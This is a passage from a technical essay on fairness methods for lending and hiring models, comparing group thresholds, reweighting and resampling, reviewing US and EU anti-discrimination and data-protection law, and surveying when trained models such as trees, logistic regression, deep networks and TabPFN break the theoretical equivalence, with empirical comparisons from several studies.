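The loss of accuracy from blind rules looks large partly because Lipton and colleagues compare them with group thresholds, which a lender may not be free to use. Among rules that ignore the group, the formula above gives the fewest errors for any given gap. Removing the proxies does not help with parity either. If the lender in the example saw only the bands, it would have to refuse the whole top band or accept the whole bottom one to equalise acceptance rates without lotteries. The better of these options makes 88 errors, compared with 60.6 when the lender can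 also use the district.

Ordinary blind models rely on proxies too. District is irrelevant to repayment once the group is known, but the unconstrained lender used it to guess the group, accepting the northern middle band and refusing the southern one. To prevent this, Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011 training a model with the group as an input and then replacing each applicant's group with the population average. In the example, the whole middle band would get a probability of 0.5 wherever its members live, but the gap in acceptance rates would still be 20 points.

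None of this helps a short-haired woman, or a northern member of group 0. In the hiring example, the fairness constraint also made the classifier use hair length, which the ordinary classifier did not. A lender that knows the group and wants equal rates would do less damage with a separate threshold for each group, because such thresholds are more accurate and always favour the person more likely to repay within each group. The main reason to prefer a blind rule is therefore legal.

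### Equal decisions and unequal legal risk

The methods so far fall into two pairs, and in theory both methods in a pair make the same decisions:

| Method | Where the lender uses the group |
|---|---|
| Group thresholds | Recorded group, in every decision |
| Resampled data with the group as an input | Recorded group, in training and in every decision |
| Offsets from predicted membership | Recorded group in training, estimated group in every decision |
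| Cell weights with a blind model | Recorded group in training only |

Zeng and colleagues say that pre-processing and post-processing may conflict with data protection rules, but don't say the same of in-processing. For weighting, there is little difference between pre-processing and in-processing, since the same four weights can be applied in the dataset or the loss function. If the law distinguishes between uses of group membership, it is more likely to separate using it to build a model from using it to decide about a person.

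In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification.

The clearest prohibition is Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores", or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to a practice in which public employment offices ranked each applicant only against others of the same race. If a hiring model's score counts as a test result, using different thresholds for these groups is illegal. Using a model that takes race as an input and applies one threshold is probably illegal too, because its scores are already adjusted for race.

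A blind model scores everyone by the same formula, and the closest precedent supports using one. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), white and Hispanic applicants challenged a police entrance exam. The county's advisers had chosen which sections to count, partly to reduce the exam's adverse effect on Black candidates. A federal appeals court found no violation because the county scored every candidate the same way. Choosing sections with race in mind is similar to choosing cell weights by group.

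Timing may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam after seeing that too few Black firefighters would qualify. The same opinion allows an employer to consider how to design a test to be fair to everyone before giving it. An employer that fixes its weights before scoring any applicants is in a stronger position than one that retrains after seeing who would get the jobs.

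Legal scholars disagree about how far this protection extends. Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that taking race into account to remove bias from a model is not automatically disparate treatment, and that much of this work needs no special justification as affirmative action. Ho and Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), warn that courts are likely to treat many fairness methods as affirmative action, which would expose them to constitutional challenge. This concern became more pressing in 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions and added that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". But in the same year, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which officials had adopted partly to increase diversity. The Supreme Court later declined to review that decision.

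Kim's position seems to fit weights that correct a known error in the data, such as missing records of repayment. It fits less well when an employer or lender chooses t only to equalize acceptance rates, because the group outcome is then the explicit aim.

### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. Lenders therefore can't openly set thresholds by race or sex in ordinary lending. Age is a partial exception, because Regulation B, which implements the Act, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age as long as it doesn't penalize applicants aged 62 or over for their age.

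Regulation B also affects what data lenders have for training. Mortgage lenders must ask for applicants' race and sex for monitoring purposes, but lenders generally may not ask for this information for other loans. A credit card company may therefore have no record of the race and sex data it needs to compute cell weights. It can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors in those estimates carry over to the weights.

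Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact through an "effects test" (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The test gave lenders a legal reason to look for a less harmful model. A blind model trained with fairness weights was a natural candidate because it might reduce the impact without treating any applicant differently by group.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed that reason from its own rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the agency posted the final rule on April 21, 2026 and adopted its proposal largely as written. The rule took effect on July 21. It states that the Act does not provide for disparate impact liability, and it limits for-profit lenders' use of protected characteristics in special credit programmes. These programmes had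 been one way to use group membership openly in lending decisions.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) presents the rule as a return to the core principles of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The old 1977 wording cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended an effects test.

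The courts may decide whether the changes stand. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn them. Rouzer (2026) reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. According to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, this is the second suit against the rule.

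According to Consumer Finance Monitor, disparate impact still applies to home lending under the Fair Housing Act, and the federal change does not affect state laws that recognise it. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans. A national lender could still face disparate impact claims over its mortgages and, in some states, over its credit cards.

For a lender considering cell weights, the change in federal policy reduces the legal benefit and may increase the risk. Venable reports that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Under the Bureau's proposal, a creditor would also discriminate intentionally if it used neutral criteria as proxies, designing or applying them to advantage or disadvantage people by group. A blind model trained for demographic parity arguably does this. It raises the threshold for people because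 they resemble group 1, and the lender's training records would be evidence of that. Offsets are legally riskier, since the lender calculates each applicant's probability of group membership and changes the decision accordingly. The lender could answer that it wanted to remove a disadvantage, not create one, but an applicant from the northern top band who lost a loan would disagree.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

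In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, to process such data exceptionally where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The conditions require other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, to be inadequate for the purpose. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, must not pass them to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. A lender that uses cell weights can meet the last condition by deleting the ethnicity records after training the model. A lender that uses group thresholds needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system is in use.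 Group thresholds could also amount to direct discrimination under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, and permission to process the data is no defence to that.

Offsets based on predicted group membership fall between using the protected attribute in decisions and leaving it out. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a special category. A lender that estimates each applicant's ethnicity is therefore probably processing sensitive data in every decision, even if it never asks applicants for their ethnicity. A blind model trained with cell weights can make the same decisions without producing such an estimate.

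Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender doesn't need Article 10(5) to use them in training. But the law restricts the use of sex in decisions. In 2011 the Court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference.

In a 2023 article, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius give arguments for and against adding such an exception to the GDPR. Without sensitive data, organisations can hardly test whether their systems discriminate. But collecting the data itself intrudes on people's privacy, thieves may steal it, and an organisation may use the exception as a pretext to gather it.

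In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the permission to a new Article 4a and widening it. The proposal would replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary" and extend the permission to other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else built. A bank that buys a credit model could then use sensitive data to correct ethnic bias itself, whereas under the original Article 10(5) it has to rely on its supplier to do so.

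## Where trained models break the equivalence

The proofs of equivalence hold for a lender who can choose any rule. Real training programs are limited to a family of rules, such as linear scores or small trees, so changing the threshold, the error costs or the training sample can produce different rules from that family. Very flexible models, by contrast, can fit the training data so closely that reweighting has almost no effect.

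### A tree with one split

Suppose a lender has records of 100 loans, of which 50 were repaid and 50 defaulted. Its model is a decision tree with only one yes-or-no split, on either feature 1 or feature 2. Refusing someone who would repay costs twice as much as accepting someone who would default, so the right threshold for accepting an applicant is a 1/3 probability of repayment.

| Question | Yes (accept) | No (refuse) | Errors | Cost |
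|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 30 repaid, 5 defaulted | 20 repaid, 45 defaulted | 25 | 45 |
| Feature 2 | 42 repaid, 20 defaulted | 8 repaid, 30 defaulted | 28 | 36 |

A program that minimises errors picks feature 1. Lowering the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3 then changes no decisions, because 20 of the 65 borrowers in the refused leaf repaid, and 20/65 is 0.31, which is still below 1/3. The cost stays at 45.

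If the lender instead doubles the weight of the repayers and retrains, feature 1 produces 5 + 40 = 45 weighted errors and feature 2 produces 20 + 16 = 36. The program picks feature 2, and the cost falls to 36.

The first tree doesn't split on feature 2, so moving its threshold can't recover the information in that feature. A larger tree could split on both features, and its threshold could then separate more groups of cases.

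### Logistic regression with the wrong shape

Logistic regression models the log-odds of a positive label as a linear function of the features, α + β·x. Resampling by label adds the same constant to everyone's true log-odds. If the true log-odds are linear, only the intercept α changes, and subtracting the constant from α restores the original model. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which often recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease.

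The result fails when the true log-odds are not linear. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, give a fictitious example in which half the population eats oatmeal and 10%, independently, have a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A model with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history can't represent this. The table compares the true risks with what such a model predicts, given unlimited data:

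| | True risk | Fitted to the whole population | Fitted to a balanced sample, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family history, oatmeal | 27% | 22% | 14% |
| Family history, no oatmeal | 1.8% | 6.6% | 26% |
| No family history, oatmeal | 0.005% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| No family history, no oatmeal | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

(Fithian and Hastie print the first risk as 0.37, but their log-odds of −1 correspond to 0.27.) In the whole population, the coefficient for oatmeal is 1.4, so oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by 4. In the balanced sample, the coefficient is −0.83, so oatmeal more than halves the odds.

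The sign changes because logistic regression is fitted to make probabilities right on average, and an error in the log-odds matters most where the probability is near 1/2. In the whole population, only people with a family history have much risk, so they mostly determine the fit. Balancing the sample adds about 4 to everyone's log-odds, which gives people without a family history, who are 90% of the population, enough risk to influence the fit.

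This shift can be harmless or even useful to someone who only needs decisions. Resampling makes a misspecified model fit best near the original probability that resampling moves to 1/2. Balancing moves the base rate, here 1.7%, to 1/2. At a threshold of 1.7%, both models in the table correctly select everyone with a family history. At a threshold of 20%, the model from the whole population selects the people whose risk is 27%, but the model from the balanced sample wrongly selects the people whose risk is 1.8%. A lender who resamples for one threshold and later corrects the scores for a very different one could make the same kind of mistake.

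A researcher who has only a resampled dataset can weight each row by the inverse of its chance of selection. In large samples, this recovers the fit to the whole population, although the estimates are noisier. *The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples* (1989) recommended a weighted estimator to social scientists and advised them not to treat a sample selected by outcome as a random one unless they really believed the logistic model was correct.

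Fithian and Hastie's own method selects rows by their features as well as their labels. It starts from a rough pilot model and tends to keep the rows whose labels are unlikely under that model. If the pilot approaches the whole-population fit as the data grow, so does the final estimate. When the logistic model is correct and the pilot comes from separate data, the final estimate's variance is exactly twice that of a fit to all the data, however few rows are kept.

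### Training costs that differ from the costs of use

Retraining with the right costs doesn't always produce the best rule in the model family. A linear classifier accepts when w·x + b is positive. Moving its threshold changes only the intercept b, while training with new costs also changes the slope w. Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz (2006), in *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers*, studied both changes in support vector machines, which minimise a surrogate loss. If the best possible rule isn't linear, the line that minimises the surrogate loss can differ from the line that minimises the actual cost, even with infinite data.

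A proof for two surrogate losses, one of them close to logistic loss, covers the case where each class is a mixture of Gaussian distributions. It shows that if one error costs far more than the other, training should almost always use a less extreme cost ratio than the real one. At moderate ratios, the best training ratio may be more extreme than the real one.

No simple formula gives the best training ratio, so Bach and colleagues recommend training at many ratios, trying every intercept for each slope, and using cross-validation to choose the combination with the lowest actual cost. They compared this search with training a model once at the costs that apply in use, on 11 datasets with 1,000 cost ratios each. The search significantly reduced the cost at 97% of the ratios on one dataset, at 42% to 50% on three others, and at fewer than 20% on the remaining seven. It never significantly increased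 the cost.

Re-tuning the intercept alone produced much of the gain. At one ratio on a simulated dataset, chosen because the gain there was largest, the cost fell from 0.37 to about 0.015 whether the search covered both slope and intercept or only the intercept. The full search did significantly better than re-tuning the intercept at no more than 26% of the ratios on any dataset. A lender who trains with unequal costs should therefore still check the threshold afterwards.

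### When correcting a finished model is not enough

A limited model can cause larger losses under a fairness constraint. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which post-processing does no better than random guessing, although a simple and accurate fair rule exists.

Suppose half of all applicants would repay (label 1) and half would not (label 0). Group membership A matches the label for 90% of applicants, and a single feature X matches it for 80%. Among people with the same label, A and X are independent. The most accurate classifier accepts everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0, and it is wrong for 10% of applicants. A classifier that accepts everyone with X = 1 and refuses everyone else satisfies equalized odds but is wrong for 20%.

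Suppose the lender has trained the first classifier and kept only its decisions, which contain no information beyond the applicant's group. To equalise the error rates, post-processing must accept applicants from both groups at the same rate, regardless of whether they would repay, and half of its decisions are wrong.

Keeping the scores solves the problem here. In group 1, the true class probability is 0.97 for people with X = 1 and 0.69 for the others. In group 0, the corresponding probabilities are 0.31 and 0.03. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 therefore accept exactly the people with X = 1. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' guarantee for accurate scores.

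If the model may use only one feature, however, it uses A, because A predicts repayment better than X. Everyone in a group then gets the same score, so even a pair of thresholds on its scores cannot separate the applicants by X. Woodworth and colleagues prove versions of this result for linear models with few features and for those with small coefficients.

Reweighting the training data does work in this example. Kamiran–Calders weights make group and label independent, so A no longer predicts repayment in the weighted data, while X still matches the label 80% of the time. A one-feature model trained on these data therefore uses X. It satisfies equalized odds only because X is independent of group among people with the same label, so the example doesn't show that the weights always succeed where thresholds fail.

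Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training. Their procedure first trains a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint and then corrects it using separate data. They also show that finding the best fair classifier is computationally hard in general, and propose a weaker version of equalized odds that makes training practical.

### Learners that hardly respond to class proportions

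The one-split example assumed a tree that chooses its question by counting weighted errors. Most tree programs instead choose the question that leaves the purest groups, and this makes them much less sensitive to resampling. Elkan proved a result about it, Theorem 3, for measures of impurity of the form p^α·(1 − p)^β, where p is the share of positives in a leaf. The total impurity after a split is

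I = Σ_v P(v)·P(1 | v)^α·P(0 | v)^β,

where v runs over the possible answers, and 1 and 0 are the labels. Applying Bayes' rule to the two conditional probabilities gives

I = P(1)^α·P(0)^β·Σ_v P(v)^(1 − α − β)·P(v | 1)^α·P(v | 0)^β.

If α + β = 1, the factor P(v) disappears from the sum. The remaining terms depend only on the distribution of answers within each label, which resampling by label doesn't change. The factor in front of the sum is the same for every question. The tree therefore chooses the same question whatever the class proportions.

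The measure √(p(1 − p)) has this property. In the one-split example, the total impurity is 42.2 for feature 1 and 44.5 for feature 2. Doubling the repayers multiplies both totals by √2, so the tree still splits on feature 1 and the cost stays at 45.

The widely used Gini index is proportional to p(1 − p), so α + β = 2 and the theorem's invariance doesn't hold. Elkan expects resampling to have little effect anyway, because all the standard measures are similar. In the example, a Gini tree also keeps feature 1 when the repayers' weight doubles. It switches to feature 2 only when repayers count about 3.3 times as much as defaulters. A weight of 3.5 brings the cost down to 36, but a weight of 4 makes the tree accept everyone, at a cost of 50. The right training weight is therefore higher than the 2 that Elkan's Theorem 1 gives.

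If resampling doesn't change an unpruned tree's splits, it is equivalent to moving the threshold, because both only relabel the same leaves. Naive Bayes behaves similarly because it models each class separately, so changing the class proportions alters only its estimate of the base rate. This explains why Maloof found almost identical curves for the three methods with naive Bayes.

Pruning, which removes branches that don't seem to improve the tree, is much more sensitive to class balance. Elkan notes that when one class is rare, the tree program C4.5 often prunes to a single leaf that predicts the common class for everyone. Changing the threshold can't restore the lost branches, but resampling before training might have kept them. The studies Elkan cites favour little or no pruning, with smoothed probabilities in small leaves.

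A decision tree may keep splitting until each leaf contains only one label. Every estimated probability is then 0 or 1, so changing the weights or the threshold doesn't change any decision, just as when the features predict the label perfectly. Much the same can happen with large neural networks.

### Networks that fit every training example

When a model can't avoid making mistakes, weights determine which ones it makes. A large network may make none on its training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still affect such a network's decisions about new cases.

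In one experiment, researchers trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, using 17 class weightings that ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained the network nine times with each weighting, from different random starting points. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relationship to that number. The researchers then took a majority vote over the nine runs to get one label per weighting for each test image. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label, while individual runs with the same weighting agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since voting removes some randomness, but the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random start.

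When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, making some labels unpredictable, the network could still fit them all and the weights still had little effect. The cause was therefore not simply that cats and dogs are easy to distinguish in principle. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

A result about linear models suggests why. On data that a line can separate perfectly, logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up all the model's parameters always reduces it further. Write an example's score, counted as positive when the model gets it right, as r·m. Here r is the overall size of the parameters and m is the example's distance from the boundary. When the score is large, an example with weight v contributes a loss of about

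v·e^(−r·m) = e^(−r·(m − ln(v)/r)).

Giving an example a weight of v has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by ln(v)/r. For v = 256, that is 0.55 when r is 10 and 0.0055 when r is 1,000, and the effect vanishes as r grows. The examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss, and whatever the weights, the boundary approaches the maximum-margin separator, the line as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

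Soudry and co-authors proved this convergence for linear models in 2017, and later work proved versions of it for deep linear networks. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed a theory of the effect that Byrd and Lipton observed.

Down-sampling differs from weighting because deleting examples changes which points are near the boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other, and weights meant to correct the imbalance did not reverse the shift. Copies behave like weights because they add no new points. For this kind of network, down-sampling can therefore change decisions when weights and copies can't, but the lender loses data.

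The usual search for a fairness penalty also fails when a model fits its training data perfectly. On that data, the model has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so it appears to satisfy equalized odds. Its acceptance rate for each group equals that group's share of positive labels, whatever penalty t the lender tries. To find out whether changing t has any effect, the lender has to measure disparity on data the model hasn't seen.

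### Keeping the weights effective

Early stopping ends training before the effect of the weights disappears. Many models are trained this briefly even without early stopping. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, while in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the results under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain how loss weights affect learning early in training. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without loss weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With them, it was learning all these distinctions by about step 70.

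In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of its signal in the labels, and rare classes have weaker signals. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the learning speeds roughly equal but do not change the final model. The effective cost ratio under early stopping therefore depends on when training ends, which Elkan's formula does not account for.

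Regularisation limits how far the parameters can grow, so r stays finite and the weights keep some influence. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, as expected from the argument about r. But with L2, the strength of the penalty partly determines how the model trades one type of error against the other. The evidence for L2 is also mixed, since a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that it did not restore the effect when the classes were imbalanced.

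Another option is to keep the network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which is a linear model with far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights work here but need to be larger than the standard theory suggests. Let π₊ be the share of the rarer class, π₋ the share of the other, and δ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. For squared loss and Gaussian classes, the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two classes' error rates is

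π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1)·δ/(2π₊ − δ).

The first term is the usual weight and the second corrects for limited data. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the examples and there are five examples per feature (δ = 0.2), the weight is 4 + 3 = 7, whereas with unlimited data it would be 4. Once δ reaches 2π₊, here 0.4, no finite weight equalises the two error rates. Deleting examples from the larger class until the classes are the same size also equalises them, but both are then higher than with the corrected weight.

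Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs of faces, 21% of which showed straight hair, and on images of trucks and planes. They counted only the few dimensions that explained nearly all the variation in the network's features, three for the faces and two for the vehicles. With 20 retraining images of faces, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8, and using it substantially reduced the error rate of the worse-off class. The formula didn't predict the best weight exactly, and with 1,000 images the usual weight wasn't the best either. The correction also goes in the opposite direction from Bach and colleagues' advice for extreme costs, which is a good reason to choose training weights on held-out data and not from a formula alone.

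Another remedy is logit adjustment, which Menon and co-authors proposed for rare classes. It adds an offset to every score inside the loss during training and drops it afterwards. For a lender with threshold c, the offset is ln(c/(1 − c)). A well-fitted model's score plus the offset equals the applicant's log-odds, so the score alone is positive exactly when η(x) exceeds c. Using the offset ln(H_a/(1 − H_a)) for each group a would produce group thresholds in the same way.

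On data that the model can separate perfectly, the effect of an added offset fades with training, as the effect of a weight does. When the score s is large, an offset o multiplies a repayer's loss by a constant, from about e^(−s) to e^(−o)·e^(−s). Multiplying the score by a factor Δ has a lasting effect, because the loss becomes e^(−Δ·s) and the relative change grows with the score. If Δ is half as large for one class as for the other, the final boundary of a linear model is twice as far from the nearest examples of that class.

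Kini and colleagues combined offsets and factors in a "vector scaling" loss. One version sets them separately for each combination of group and label. According to Stromberg and colleagues, this loss overcomes the failure of weights in overparameterised models. Zhao and Thrampoulidis say early reweighting can improve such losses further. But Δ controls distances in the model's feature space, not a probability threshold, so a lender can't calculate it from a cost ratio alone.

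### Pretrained models for tabular data

Some recent models for tabular data have no training step in which the lender could apply weights. TabPFN, the best known, is a transformer pretrained on many synthetic datasets. The lender supplies past loans and their outcomes as context, along with the new applications, and the model predicts the new outcomes without changing its parameters. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025), a comparison on emergency and critical-care data, therefore applied class weights only to its trainable models and ran TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, without them.

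A lender that doesn't fine-tune the model has two of the three routes left: moving the threshold and changing which past loans appear in the context. TabPFN approximates the probability of each label given the context. If the approximation were exact and the context large, halving the number of defaulters in the context would double every applicant's predicted odds of repayment, as Elkan's Theorem 2 requires.

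*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports that these networks perform poorly when one class is much more common than the other. It compared corrections to the loss function, the data and the decision, and found that moving the decision threshold worked best on binary tasks, with a large improvement on the rarer class and a very small decline on the common one. However, *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026), which applied such networks to credit risk and treats resampling as a way to choose the context examples, found that this choice also affects the results.

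## What comparisons of the three routes show

Trained models can break the equivalence in many ways, but those failures matter only if they are common and large on ordinary data. In the most direct test, Zeng and colleagues applied resampling, group-specific costs and group-specific thresholds to the same data and checked whether each method produced the disparity they had specified.

### A simulation with a known optimum

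The first test used 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases from a simulated population. The features followed a normal distribution within each group-label cell, with the same spread in every cell. The true log-odds are then linear in the features within each group, so logistic regression can represent the fair Bayes-optimal classifier exactly. These were the average accuracies under demographic parity:

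| Permitted gap | Best possible | Resampling | Group costs | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| 0.1 | 73.6% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| 0.2 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |

The largest shortfall, half a percentage point, was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 0.7 points. Under equal opportunity and predictive equality, no method was more than 0.1 points below the optimum. When the permitted gap was zero, each method left an average gap of 0.013 in the test data. A test set of this size would show an average gap of about 0.012 by chance, even for a rule with no gap in the population.

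This is the easiest case for the equivalence, because the three methods must agree, apart from noise, when the logistic regression is correctly specified. The simulation confirms that the algorithms work and that 10,000 examples are enough here, but it can't show what happens when the model is misspecified.

### Requested and obtained disparity

For the second test, Zeng and colleagues trained small neural networks, with 32 hidden neurons, on three standard datasets. Adult contains census records and the task is to predict high income, with sex as the protected attribute. The COMPAS task is to predict reoffending and the law school task is to predict admission, both with race as the protected attribute. They repeated each experiment 50 times, each time using a different random 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table gives some of the average gaps in acceptance rates:

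| Data | Requested | Resampling | Group costs | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Adult | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| COMPAS | 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS | 0.12 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Law school | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.032 |

Group thresholds came closest to the requested disparity in most rows. Zeng and colleagues conclude that all three methods control disparity at the chosen level, but this seems to overstate how well group costs do so on COMPAS. When they requested a disparity of 0.06, group costs gave an average of 0.087 over 50 runs. The standard deviation was 0.047, so the standard error of the average is only about 0.007 and the overshoot is unlikely to be chance.

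A single user would see much more variation than these averages suggest. On COMPAS, the standard deviation between runs was 0.02 to 0.05 for every method, so someone who requested a gap of 0.06 could easily measure 0.02 or 0.10. Much of this variation is sampling error, because COMPAS has only about 6,000 usable records. In a test set of under 2,000 people, the sampling error of the gap is about 0.025.

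### Why two rival methods did worse

Zeng and colleagues also compared their resampling method with two other ways of changing the training data. One of these, the Disparate Impact Remover, equalises the share of positive labels across groups, as they describe it. It kept accuracy fairly high but never removed the gap in decisions between groups, because balanced data do not guarantee balanced decisions. Part of the remaining gap may also be due to the strength of the correction, which they varied only from 0.05 to 0.95, where 1 is full correction.

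FAWOS, the other method in the comparison, uses SMOTE to create extra positive examples in the disadvantaged group and leaves the other three combinations of group and label unchanged. It can close the gap, but it was less accurate than their method at every level of disparity. The example with two groups of 100 shows why. Adding repayers to group 0 lowers that group's threshold, while group 1's stays at 1/2, so the lender still accepts 60 people from group 1. To accept as many from group 0, it must accept everyone in that group's middle band and 20 of the 60 people in its bottom band. The lender then makes 64 errors, compared with 56 when both thresholds move.

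Among methods that act during training, group costs did better than two other methods on COMPAS and about as well on the other datasets. One of the two was adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the group from the classifier's output. Adversarial training never brought disparity close to zero. But Zeng and colleagues took their training settings from an earlier paper and used the same basic network throughout. Adversarial training is notoriously unstable and might have done better with settings tuned for it.

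### Undoing a fairness method

Since 2016, hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested such claims and identified two common errors in the comparisons. Researchers often gave the competing methods different underlying models, so a new method could win just by starting from better scores. They also tended to require exact equality from thresholds, while allowing the new method a small gap. (Hardt is an author of both papers, and so had a stake in the result.)

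To correct the second error, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted gap. For the first, they introduced unprocessing, which finds the group thresholds that make the fewest errors on the scores of a model trained for fairness, with no fairness constraint. In the two-group example, suppose a lender has trained a model with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 for demographic parity. The new scores of the middle bands are 0.39 in group 1 and 0.61 in group 0. Thresholds of 0.3 for group 1 and 0.7 for group 0 on these scores restore the original decisions, with 60 and 20 people accepted and 48 errors. The weighted model therefore ranks people within each group as well as the unweighted one, and its lower accuracy comes entirely from where its thresholds are set.

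They used five census tasks, each with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, and a medical survey of 49,075 people. Race was the protected attribute and equalized odds was the constraint. They ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with two, which made 11 scenarios with the medical survey. In each scenario they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method. They unprocessed every model, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, and set group thresholds on its scores for a range of permitted gaps.

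In all 11 scenarios, this one model with different thresholds matched or beat every other model on the test data, within 95% confidence intervals. None of the scenarios showed the failures in Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples, where thresholds on a finished model perform badly. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting, which produced the best scores on all five census tasks, comes close to the true class probabilities on tabular data. They did not test images or text.

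Fairness methods can still be useful in training. With four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from gradient boosting combined with a fairness method on three of the five census tasks, and was an ordinary model on the other two. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may have benefited from using more computation.

The study also gives more evidence about group costs than about resampling. It included the two algorithms of Agarwal and colleagues, which repeatedly reweight the data, but its two pre-processing methods transform the features without changing the proportions of the group-label cells. The poor results of those pre-processing methods are therefore not evidence against resampling.

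Cruz and Hardt deliberately left out two popular benchmarks, COMPAS and the German credit data. Researchers have found measurement bias in COMPAS and features that leak the outcome. The German credit data have only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and their coding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. Newer data can also be uninformative. With two racial groups, the best unconstrained models on two of the census tasks had a gap below 0.01, leaving almost nothing for a fairness method to correct.

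### Public services and health care

Benchmarks also leave out practical limits, such as a fixed number of places. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, used four problems in which an organisation can help only the people or projects at highest risk: mental health outreach to former jail inmates in Kansas, housing inspections in California, school dropout in El Salvador, and classroom projects seeking donations. They aimed for equal true positive rates, so that people who needed help were equally likely to get it in either group. They trained on earlier periods and tested on later ones. Without correction, the true positive rates differed by between 30% and 100%.

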